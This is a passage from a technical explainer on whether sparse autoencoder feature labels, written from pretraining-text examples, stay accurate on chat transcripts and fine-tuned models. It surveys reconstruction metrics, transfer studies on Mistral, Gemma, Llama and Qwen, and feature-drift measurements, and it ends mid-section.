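# Do sparse autoencoder feature labels from pretraining text hold on chat, instruction and agent text?

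## How does a latent get its label, and what can change the label's meaning?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each entry in that set is a latent. Researchers use dictionaries because the numbers inside a language model are hard to read, while many latents seem to switch on for something recognisable, such as a famous bridge or an error in a program. A dictionary can hold tens of thousands or even millions of latents, too many for people to inspect one by one, so a second language model usually writes a short label for each latent based on the texts that switch it on most strongly.

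Those texts mostly come from the web pages, books and code that language models are first trained on. People then apply the labels to conversations between a user and an assistant, to records of a model working with software tools, and to models that later training has altered. A label may not still describe its latent in those places, so this has to be tested.

### Activations, the residual stream and the dictionary

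A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, and every layer reads that list and adds its own result. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called the activations there. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the list has 4,096 numbers.

The model's activation space has far too few dimensions for each concept to have its own. The usual hypothesis, known as superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in this space, and that the directions can overlap a little because only a few concepts are present at once. A dictionary tries to recover those directions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, and the smaller ones have 32,768 latents each, eight for every dimension.

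Write $x$ for the activation vector. The dictionary has an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the latents that fired:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Each latent therefore has two vectors. The better $x$ lines up with the latent's row of $W_{enc}$, the more strongly the latent fires. Its column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. Training adjusts both vectors to make the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping few latents active, but the two vectors need not be the same.

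The function $\sigma$ settles which latents count as firing, and three versions are common.

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest. Training then needs a penalty on the total activation, or too many latents stay on. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and got fewer than 300 active latents per token on average, out of as many as 34 million.
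- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values for each token and sets all others to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold, and so judges each latent on its own.

The choice of activation function affects how latents behave on unfamiliar text. Under TopK, a latent can be inactive merely because $K$ others activated more strongly, so whether it fires depends on the other latents. He et al. trained with TopK at $K=50$ and then switched to a JumpReLU threshold, under which a latent no longer has to outrank others to fire. They set the threshold so that 50 latents fire on average across the training text, but the average can change on other text. It rose to 55 when they used documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the length of the training passages.

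### From top examples to a label

Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and their labels, has a page for each latent in the smaller Llama Scope dictionaries. For example, it labels latent 27528 at layer 22 as "instances of the word 'chat' in various contexts related to chat services or technologies".

The page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in total. They come from SlimPajama, a corpus of web pages, code, books and papers that also supplied the dictionary's training text. For every token, the pipeline runs the encoder on the residual stream after layer 22 and records how strongly latent 27528 fires. The latent fires on 0.014% of tokens. If that rate refers to the same prompts, it fired on about 440 tokens in total, and the label is based on the few where it fired most strongly.

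GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the label using Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* method, which is adapted from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the labelling model in OpenAI's method receives each text as a list of tokens, one per line, with each token's activation beside it. The model then writes a phrase that fits the pattern.

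To score a label, a model reads the label and a text, without seeing the activations, and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The correlation between predicted and true activations is the simulation score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that need less compute and treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a model judges from the label whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

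Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples missed many of the weaker activations on these tests, even without any change of corpus. These labels were concise and good at ruling out text where the latent is inactive. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths covered more, but were sometimes so broad that they became vague. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) samples across this range and discards every latent whose label scores below a set threshold. In newer methods, such as the one in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a label, tests it and revises it.

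A latent's label also depends on the labelling method. Neuronpedia shows two labels for a latent at layer 17 of Llama Scope. GPT-4o mini wrote "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a different method, described explanatory or instructional text that introduces material or guides readers through it. These labels may describe much the same text on web pages, but they lead to different predictions for an assistant's step-by-step answer, which guides a reader but doesn't explain the purpose of a document.

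### Three readings of a label

People read a label such as "chat" as at least three different claims: that the latent fires on the word "chat", that its decoder direction is how the model encodes the idea of chat services, and that the model is more likely to write about chat services when the latent is active. Top examples are direct evidence only for the claim about what the latent fires on, and only within the corpus they came from.

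A latent's top examples are the texts in a corpus $S$ that give the largest $f_i(x)$. Replacing $S$ can change the list completely, even though the model and the dictionary stay the same. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) first reported this for single neurons. One neuron in BERT, an early language model, appeared to track song titles in questions from Quora and historical events in sentences from Wikipedia.

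A good simulation score doesn't remove the limit, because the scoring texts normally come from the same source as the labelling texts. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on a different kind of text, since they only describe a correlation. Paulo and colleagues, however, found that scores changed little when the examples came from outside the dictionary's own training set. The corpora they name, RedPajama and the Pile, are both general pretraining mixtures, so this is some evidence that scores hold up across web corpora, but not that they hold up on chat.

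The corpus also determines which latents have any examples to label. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, in passages of 256 tokens. On the Pile, which they considered closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used artificial prompts to try to activate latents of the smaller Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia's data had marked as dead. They succeeded with 62% of those in the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one other token, which is hardly natural text, so this doesn't show that the latents are useful. It does show that latents that never fire on one corpus can fire on other input.

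#### What the decoder direction represents

A latent's decoder direction stays fixed after training, whatever the input text, but it does not establish the latent's meaning on its own. Researchers can compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. He et al. found that the neighbours of a latent for disasters in human history also concerned wars, pandemics and financial crises. They caution that similarity in direction does not directly measure similarity in meaning, and they inferred the neighbours' meanings from top examples, which are also the evidence for the labels.

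It is also doubtful that each direction is a natural unit of the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. On Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents had a close counterpart in the other run, and on the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found more overlap, with the average latent reappearing in about 75% of the other runs. But their model was small, and they compared only decoder directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

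In the GPT-2 study, the latents that did not reappear across runs mattered less for reconstruction and tended to respond to surface features such as word fragments and punctuation. Together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. A latent with a neat label may therefore belong to only one of several workable ways to divide the space.

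#### What the latent does to the output

Latent 27528 is a small example of how the text that activates a latent can differ from the text the latent promotes. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token shows which tokens the direction favours. For this latent, Neuronpedia lists "ting", "roulette", "anooga", "rooms" and "bots" among the top tokens, which complete "chatting", "Chatroulette", "Chattanooga", "chatrooms" and "chatbots". Chattanooga is a city in Tennessee that has nothing to do with chat services, and the label doesn't cover it. The latent therefore seems to help the model finish words that begin with "chat", whatever they mean. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the calculation skips the layers between 22 and the output.

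Gur-Arieh and colleagues systematically compared what activates a latent with what it promotes in the model's output. In one of their examples, the activating texts concern competition in business and finance, while the latent promotes the concept of war. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. The researchers read through 100 latents whose labels had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. Descriptions based on inputs and on promoted tokens were similar for 41% of these latents and had no clear relation for 13%. The researchers also amplified latents and had a judge model match the resulting text to a label. Labels based on top activating examples generally did worse on this test than labels based on promoted tokens, but better at predicting what activates the latent.

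Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), audited OpenAI's neuron labels and judged even the best-scoring ones far from faithful. Arad and colleagues, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), found that latents whose activations match their favoured tokens can be poor tools for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a newer recipe that attempts to replicate a labelling method of Anthropic's, shows the labelling model a latent's ten most favoured tokens as well as its top examples. A reader can't tell from the resulting label which of these two kinds of evidence a given word came from.

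*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in a chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. Based on its top examples, the latent was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that the speaker is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about identity contained a disclaimer. According to the label, increasing the latent's activation should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at higher steering strength the disclaimers disappeared. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so some of this change may be damage from steering too hard. A similar switch in Gemma 2 2B, from disclaimers to a collective "we", was cleaner.

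However, a label can be right about both input and output, and still hold on a different kind of text. In the method's best-known success, Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its highest natural value, Claude identified itself as the bridge. They had picked the label from ordinary text but ran the test on prompts in the "Human:" and "Assistant:" format. The dictionary's training data contained no such prompts. But they chose this latent for its straightforward meaning, and they say that such examples aren't representative.

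They also distinguish specificity, whether the concept is present whenever the latent fires, from sensitivity, whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present. They measured specificity and found it high for strong activations, but sensitivity was much harder to quantify. Top examples are also better evidence of specificity than of sensitivity, since they consist entirely of texts on which the latent fired.

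### What changes between a web page and a chat

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to continue text. A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, or fine-tuned, to follow instructions and converse. It receives conversations in a chat template, a fixed layout whose control tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. The conversation may come from a stored collection or be a rollout, which is text the model under study generated in reply to a prompt.

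Going from a labelled web corpus to a chat transcript can therefore involve several changes, and they threaten a label in different ways.

| Change | What stays the same | How a label could fail |
|---|---|---|
| New text, same model | The model and the dictionary | The latent also fires on things that the old corpus lacked |
| Same text, fine-tuned model | The words and the dictionary | The same words produce different activations, or later layers use the direction differently |
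| New text and fine-tuned model | The dictionary | Either of the above, with no way to tell which |
| New formatting | The wording of the messages | Control tokens alter the activations, on themselves and on the tokens after them |

Studies that sound alike often test different rows of the table. Templeton et al. trained their dictionaries on activations from the fine-tuned Claude, using text that resembled its pretraining data. When they moved to conversations, the text and formatting changed but the model did not. He et al. trained on the base Llama and tested on its chat version with real user conversations, so the model, text and formatting all changed at once. Two of the three dictionaries that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used also came from base models, so their mislabelled latents may reflect either the move to a chat model or a weakness that the labels had from the start. A concept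 that is common in chats but rare in the dictionary's training text may also have no latent of its own, a possibility that no row covers.

Most transfer studies report on the dictionary as a whole, using some version of these measures.

- L0 is the average number of latents active on a token.
- The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses. It equals one minus the explained variance, which He and colleagues define as $1 - \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 / \|x\|^2$. A common variant measures variation around the average activation instead.
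- Loss recovered concerns the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, let the model carry on, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual yardstick is the damage from deleting the activations altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{deleted} - L_{reconstructed}}{L_{deleted} - L_{original}}$$

If the model's loss is normally 2 but rises to 10 with deletion and to 2.4 with reconstruction, the dictionary recovers 95% of the increase caused by deletion. Some papers report only the raw increase with reconstruction, which is 0.4 here.

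These numbers don't measure whether a label is accurate. L0 could be 50 on both web text and chats even if different latents fire on each, or if the same latent fires for a new reason. Good values on chat text therefore don't show whether the labels hold there, though bad values would be a reason to distrust the labels, since the latents would no longer account for what the model is doing.

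## Does a dictionary trained on a base model still work on its fine-tuned versions?

Most people use chat models, but most of the dictionaries researchers can download were trained on base models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released dictionaries for seven Qwen models and trained them on the base version of six. One reason is that training dictionaries takes a lot of computing. Training the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3 (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Fine-tuning a model takes much less, so new versions appear much faster than anyone could train dictionaries for them.

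The usual shortcut is to run the base model's dictionary, with its labels, on the fine-tuned model's activations. This only makes sense if the dictionary can at least reconstruct those activations, and most transfer studies have measured how well it does so.

### The first test, on Mistral-7B

In a July 2024 test that later work builds on, four researchers trained one dictionary on Mistral-7B, an open model with 32 layers, and another on its chat version, Mistral-7B Instruct. Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents and was trained on the residual stream entering layer 16. The researchers then swapped the dictionaries and measured how well each one reconstructed the other model's activations.

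Both dictionaries were trained on the Pile, and the main test used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the same dataset, with no chat template. It therefore tested the dictionaries on a fine-tuned model but not on chat text. The researchers also excluded abnormally large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly on special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, because the swapped dictionaries failed badly on them.

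On the chat model, the dictionary trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the loss, and the one trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. The researchers concluded that dictionaries usually transfer, and that the residual streams of a base model and its chat version are often very similar.

Loss recovered can hide differences between dictionaries, though, because it measures reconstructions against deleting the activations altogether. Deletion raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any sensible reconstruction scores in the high nineties. The loss rose by 0.10 with the base dictionary and 0.08 with the chat dictionary, so the base dictionary's increase was small but a quarter larger. Other measures show a clearer gap. The base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance, against 69.2% for the chat dictionary, even though it used more latents per token (126 against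 101).

The reverse swap worked less well. The chat dictionary explained 52.6% of the variance on the base model, compared with 68.1% for the base model's own dictionary, and raised the loss by 0.28 instead of 0.12.

### Instructions and replies

The same researchers ran a much smaller test on chat text. They had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of tasks for training chat models, always choosing the most likely next token. They then inserted the reconstructions either only at the user's prompt tokens or only at the model's reply tokens. The table shows these results beside the ones on the Pile, all for Mistral-7B Instruct.

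| Text | Dictionary | Latents per token | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Chat | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Pile | Base | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| User prompts | Chat | 95 | 100.9% | −0.08 | 62.6% |
| User prompts | Base | 147 | 99.95% | 0.00 | 52.3% |
| Rollouts | Chat | 168 | 97.67% | 0.30 | 54.4% |
| Rollouts | Base | 190 | 97.42% | 0.33 | 49.7% |

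The loss figures for user prompts are a poor measure of how well a dictionary works. Fine-tuning trains a chat model to write replies, not to predict what users will type, so it predicts user prompts poorly. A slightly wrong reconstruction of its activations can even improve those predictions, which is how the chat dictionary "recovered" more than 100% of the loss.

On the replies, the base dictionary's reconstruction roughly tripled the model's loss, from 0.16 to 0.49. The normal loss was so low because the model had picked its own most likely words. Recovery was still 97.42%, almost as high as on the Pile, so that figure understates the damage. The chat dictionary, which was also trained only on the Pile, raised the loss nearly as much, which suggests that the unfamiliar text was the main problem.

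The variance figures show the same pattern. The base dictionary explained 68.1% of the variance on the base model with Pile text. Switching to the chat model on the same text lowered this to 60.9%, and switching the text to the chat model's own replies caused a larger drop, to 49.7%. The exact split between the two drops is not very reliable, because fifty instructions are a small sample and the amount of variance to explain differs between texts. The ranking is better supported, since *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the text hurt performance more than changing the model, on average over six models.

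The 2024 result's headline number was measured on a chat model reading web text, which matters for how people cite it. When a chat model was writing replies, the reconstruction missed half of the variance in the activations, and the labels describe only the half it captured.

### A model where transfer failed

The researchers repeated the test on two smaller model pairs. The base dictionary transferred about as well on Qwen1.5 0.5B as it had on Mistral, but it failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B.

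Gemma's chat model had a normal loss of 3.13 on the Pile. Replacing its activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss to 10.12, compared with 12.45 when the activations were deleted. The base dictionary used 219 latents per token, while the chat model's own dictionary used 60. The base dictionary's reconstruction had an explained variance of −1,499%, which means its squared error was about sixteen times that of always guessing the average activation. On the chat model's own replies, the reconstruction gave a loss of 19.45, worse than the 12.73 from deleting the activations.

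The proposed explanation for the failure on Gemma is that its chat version differs unusually much from its base version. The researchers compared the weights of base and chat models and found a much larger difference for Gemma than for other pairs. This explanation is plausible because a dictionary can only reconstruct activations that resemble those it was trained on. But the evidence includes only one model on which the dictionary failed, and it doesn't show how much the weights can change before a dictionary stops working.

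Anyone who measures L0 or loss before using the labels will notice a failure this large. Mistral is a harder case for users of the labels because its standard metrics look acceptable.

### Gemma 2, Llama and the last layers

The next generation of Gemma did not have this problem. Lieberum and colleagues tested dictionaries trained on the base model on Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version. They drew prompts at random from the fine-tuning data for an earlier Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and used Gemma to generate 1,024 rollouts. For comparison, they also trained dictionaries on the instruction-tuned model, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of its 42.

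Replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionaries' reconstructions raised the loss slightly, by only a little more than the chat model's own dictionaries did. The base dictionaries also reconstructed the activations reasonably well, but the gap in FVU was wider than the gap in loss.

The two measures can disagree because they weigh errors differently. Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. FVU depends on the length of $e$ and ignores its direction. The change in loss depends on what later layers do with $e$. For small errors it is roughly

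$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx -g^\top e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^\top H e$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the slope and the curvature of the loss with respect to the activation. An error in a direction that hardly affects the next token adds to FVU and costs almost nothing in loss.

To explain this difference, Lieberum et al. speculated that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" concepts the base model already had, making some more active and others less. They suggested that it also adds a few chat-specific concepts that have little effect on next-token prediction. The base dictionary would miss these new concepts, which would raise FVU but leave the loss almost unchanged. They did not test this hypothesis, and other explanations fit the same results. For example, the missing variance could come from old concepts whose directions have rotated slightly, which might also leave the loss almost unchanged.

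If the hypothesis is right, re-weighted concepts would keep their latents, so their labels would have a good chance of surviving. Concepts that fine-tuning added would have no labels, and the loss would not show that they were missing. These could be the concepts that someone studying a chat model most wants to see, because a concept can have little influence on the average next token and still determine what the model does in a rare conversation.

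The two measures conflict even more clearly for the small Qwen pair from 2024. On Pile text, the base dictionary explained much less of the chat model's variance than the chat model's own dictionary did (59.2% against 76.1%), but it did better on loss, raising it by 0.24 against 0.43.

#### What the comparison dictionaries had read

When a study reports that a base model's dictionary does nearly as well as a chat model's own, it matters what text the chat model's dictionary was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues trained theirs on the same pretraining documents as the base dictionary, putting the user-turn marker before each document and the model-reply marker after it, as if a user had pasted the document into a chat. Its training text included no assistant replies, although the test consisted of them. The Mistral chat dictionary was trained only on the Pile. In both cases, the base dictionary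 came close to a dictionary that was also being tested on an unfamiliar kind of text. A dictionary trained on real conversations would have been harder to match.

People still often train dictionaries for chat models on web text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 because they are closer to what people deploy, but it trains on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This avoids the mismatch between base and chat models but leaves the mismatch between web and chat text, which did more harm on Mistral.

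#### Real conversations, and the deepest layers

He and colleagues used the most realistic text of the early tests, about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. They ran the conversations through the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied 64 of their base dictionaries, two for each layer. They saw no significant increase in loss or L0, except at the last layer, and concluded that the dictionaries generalise well.

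At layer 15, the reconstruction raised the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. He et al. warn against concluding that the dictionary fits the chat model better. They think predicting chat text is more robust to small errors in the activations. The same warning applies to their general conclusion, because it relies on loss and L0 and not on explained variance, the measure that worsened most for the Mistral and Gemma 2 dictionaries.

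Several other studies have found the most problems in the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on its base version transferred to its instruction-tuned version at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23 but clearly worsened the loss at layer 27, the deepest tested. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a small Qwen chat model through further training on maths problems, using dictionaries trained on all stages of the model together. The largest change in any latent's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

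This pattern would make sense if fine-tuning mainly changes which words a model outputs, since the layers nearest the output determine the final choice. People using labels can therefore infer little about the last layers from a transfer result in the middle ones. The Mistral and Gemma 2 tests covered no layer in the last quarter of their models.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a dictionary for the last layer of the base Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version, using 549 items where the model had refused or answered incorrectly. The dictionary explained about 50% of the variance, which the paper describes as marginal. An earlier check gave 82%, but it mistakenly used activations from four layers earlier.

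### Following single latents

These numbers all describe whole dictionaries, but a label applies to a single latent. A team of participants in an AI safety course came closer to testing labels by checking whether individual latents kept firing on the same tokens after fine-tuning.

They chose two models that other people had fine-tuned for narrow skills, a Mistral-7B trained on maths problems and a Gemma-2b trained on Python code. They used public dictionaries from the base models, with 65,536 latents at layer 8 for Mistral and 16,384 at layer 6 for Gemma. The Python model had started from Gemma's chat version, so it was two rounds of training away from the model the dictionary came from. Transfer had already failed on this first-generation Gemma.

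First the team measured how similar the activations were before and after fine-tuning. Then they ran the usual tests on the whole dictionary, on about 256,000 tokens. For the final step they took a sample of up to 1,000 latents from each dictionary, leaving out those that fire almost never or almost always. For each latent $i$ they ran the same tokens $t$ through both models and computed the correlation

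$$r_i = \mathrm{corr}_t\big(f_i(x_t^{\text{base}}),\, f_i(x_t^{\text{tuned}})\big)$$

A value of 1 means the latent fires on the same tokens in both models, with the same pattern of strong and weak activations.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, maths | Gemma-2b, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity of activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
| Latents per token, before and after | 83 and 90 | 54 and 85 |
| Rise in loss from reconstruction, before and after | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.51 and 4.21 |
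| Explained variance, before and after | 0.68 and 0.58 | 0.97 and −10.27 |
| Mean correlation per latent | 0.958 | 0.39 |

For Mistral, this is good evidence that labels still hold when the model changes, since a latent that fires on the same tokens as before still fits its description. But explained variance fell by ten points. If the latents behaved almost as before while the activations changed, most of that drop must come from something new that the dictionary couldn't express, or from a change in strength, which correlation doesn't measure. Lieberum et al. had proposed a similar explanation for Gemma 2.

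For Gemma, the average latent no longer fired in the same places. In the base model, 48.1% of the dictionary's latents never fired on the sample, compared with only 0.1% in the Python model. The latents that began firing had no earlier examples from which anyone could have written a label, though the ones the team examined fired weakly. About 10% of the ordinary latents kept a correlation above 0.8. The team suggested that any of these with a clear meaning in the base model would probably keep it, but also said the result might be noise and did not read the latents' examples to check.

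#### A correction about outputs

The team also tested whether the latents still had the same effect on the output. They scored the tokens that each decoder direction favours, once with the base model's output matrix and once with the fine-tuned model's, and correlated the two. The correlation was 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. At first they took this as a sign that the latents' effects had survived even in Gemma.

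They later corrected this reading. Both calculations used the same decoder direction, which comes from the dictionary, so only the output matrix could differ. The high score therefore meant that fine-tuning had hardly changed that matrix. They had not tested whether the fine-tuned model still represented the concept along the same direction, and they added that Gemma's reconstruction was too poor to tell.

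The list of tokens a feature promotes, like those shown on Neuronpedia, will look almost the same for a base model and its chat version, but that similarity is not evidence that the feature's label has transferred.

The positive result for Mistral is also limited. The team ran both models on the dictionary's training text, which is the kind of text that labels come from too. They did not test the maths model on maths problems, where its fine-tuning should matter most. A latent could have a correlation of 0.95 on web pages but behave quite differently on worked solutions, and this experiment could not have detected the difference.

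### Why a good reconstruction doesn't settle a label

When a reconstruction is as poor as Gemma's, the active latents don't add up to what the model is representing, so each label needs its own evidence. A good reconstruction doesn't remove that need. A dictionary has many more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so different sets of latents can add up to the same vector. Suppose that three latents in a two-dimensional space have the directions $d_A = (1, 0)$, $d_B = (0, 1)$ and $d_C = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then

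$$5\,d_C = (3, 4) = 3\,d_A + 4\,d_B$$

If C is labelled "customer complaints", A "apologies" and B "requests for money", then C alone or A and B together can reconstruct the same activation perfectly, but their labels describe it differently. The encoder always gives the same latents for identical activations, but fine-tuning changes the activations slightly, and a slight change can push C below its firing threshold and A and B above theirs. The list of active labels then changes completely, while the FVU stays near zero.

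A label can also fail while the same latents remain in use. If fine-tuning leads the model to use direction C for every user message, not just complaints, then C will fire on all of them and the reconstruction will be excellent, but the complaint label will be wrong most of the time.

In experiments with artificial data, dictionaries can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries of exactly the right size to find them. When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers believe is true of real models, all four types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance. That is slightly more than the Mistral dictionaries explained on their own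 models. Yet three of the four types found only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

They also trained dictionaries on real language models while holding some of the dictionaries' parts at or near random values. These reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for normal dictionaries, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 on an automatic test of how well labels predict activations. So a label can describe fairly well when a latent fires even if the latent's decoder direction is close to random. This is a problem for reading the label as a claim about how the model represents a concept, but less of one for the narrower claim that the latent fires on a certain kind of text.

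Similar activations don't guarantee that the latents will stay the same either. The 2024 researchers attributed successful transfer to the similarity of the two residual streams, and similarity did accompany success in the course team's two cases. But Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 chat model on a reasoning task and found that, at layer 22 of 26, the cosine similarity between activations before and after was 0.96 for the raw activations and only 0.557 for the latents. This is possible because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by a vector 28% as long as either one, which is enough to push many latents across their thresholds. The maths version of Mistral had almost the same similarity in its raw activations, but its latents barely changed. The two results don't contradict each other, because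 Chopra compared all latents on each token, whereas the course team followed each latent across tokens, and the models, layers and texts also differed. They do show that the similarity of the raw activations isn't enough to predict whether the latents will change. Galichin and colleagues reached a similar view from a larger comparison, in which reconstruction remained good although the active latents were often quite different.

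Researchers who need a transferred latent for a particular purpose can test that latent directly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this after finding that its dictionary explained only half of the variance. The paper treats reconstruction quality as secondary and relies on intervening on the selected latents, which flipped the outcome in all 30 cases tried. This is solid evidence that the latents influence the chat model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a label written from web pages describes when they fire in a conversation.

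## Do the same latents fire after fine-tuning?

A label describes the text on which a latent fires, so comparing the active latents before and after fine-tuning tests labels more directly than comparing reconstructions does. In 2026, Galichin and colleagues made this comparison for the base and chat versions of six models, and Chopra made it for one small chat model trained further on four narrow tasks. Both found that many of the active latents change. It is harder to tell whether their meanings change too, because a latent can start or stop firing even if its label is still accurate.

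### Changing the text, then the model

Galichin and colleagues propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents fire, and how strongly, and that it rarely creates new concepts. They call this hypothesis feature drift. The Gemma Scope team had made a similar guess, that fine-tuning "re-weights" old concepts.

The six models were Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. For each base model, the researchers trained dictionaries on two billion tokens of SlimPajama, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. Every dictionary has 65,536 latents and keeps the 100 strongest on each token. The chat text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

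They measured FVU for the base model on web text, the base model on chat text, and the chat model on chat text. Switching from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5% (presumably percentage points), and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore occurred in the base model, before any fine-tuning.

The split between the model's effect and the text's effect depends on which is changed first, and the researchers didn't measure FVU for the chat model on web text. The 2024 test on Mistral-7B changed the model first, and the model change accounted for a larger share of the drop in explained variance than these researchers found. It lowered explained variance by about 7 points, and the text change lowered it by 11.

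Galichin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the chat models with chat text, and these had an FVU about 9% lower than the transferred ones. Since transfer had raised FVU by only 7–8%, the chat dictionaries did at least as well on conversations as the base dictionaries did on web pages, with a quarter of the training text. So chat activations don't seem to be harder to describe. The base dictionaries are less suited to them, and the gap could partly reflect concepts that those dictionaries lack.

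The two Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with hardly any loss at either step. The researchers' explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already contained a lot of conversation, which would make both chat text and the chat model less of a change. This is plausible, but they did not test it. FVU may also be a poor measure for these models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single direction carries 99.7% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, even when the first token and special tokens are excluded. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately has a very low FVU, however badly it reconstructs everything else. One of the paper's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

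With one direction that dominant, a rise of 5 points in the error on everything else would raise the total FVU by less than 0.02 points. The Qwen dictionaries could therefore have degraded as much as the others with almost no change in total FVU. But Delisle and Tan did not study transfer, and they measured one layer on short Wikipedia passages, so the direction may have been less dominant in the drift experiments. Repeating the FVU comparison with that direction removed would help distinguish the two explanations.

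### How much the active latents overlap

The 2024 researchers had explained successful transfer by the similarity of base and chat activations. To see what happens where the activations are not so similar, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. They kept only the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. Across models, the median share of such tokens was 13.0% in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in the late layers. On these tokens they computed an explained ratio (ER) and an intersection ratio (IR):

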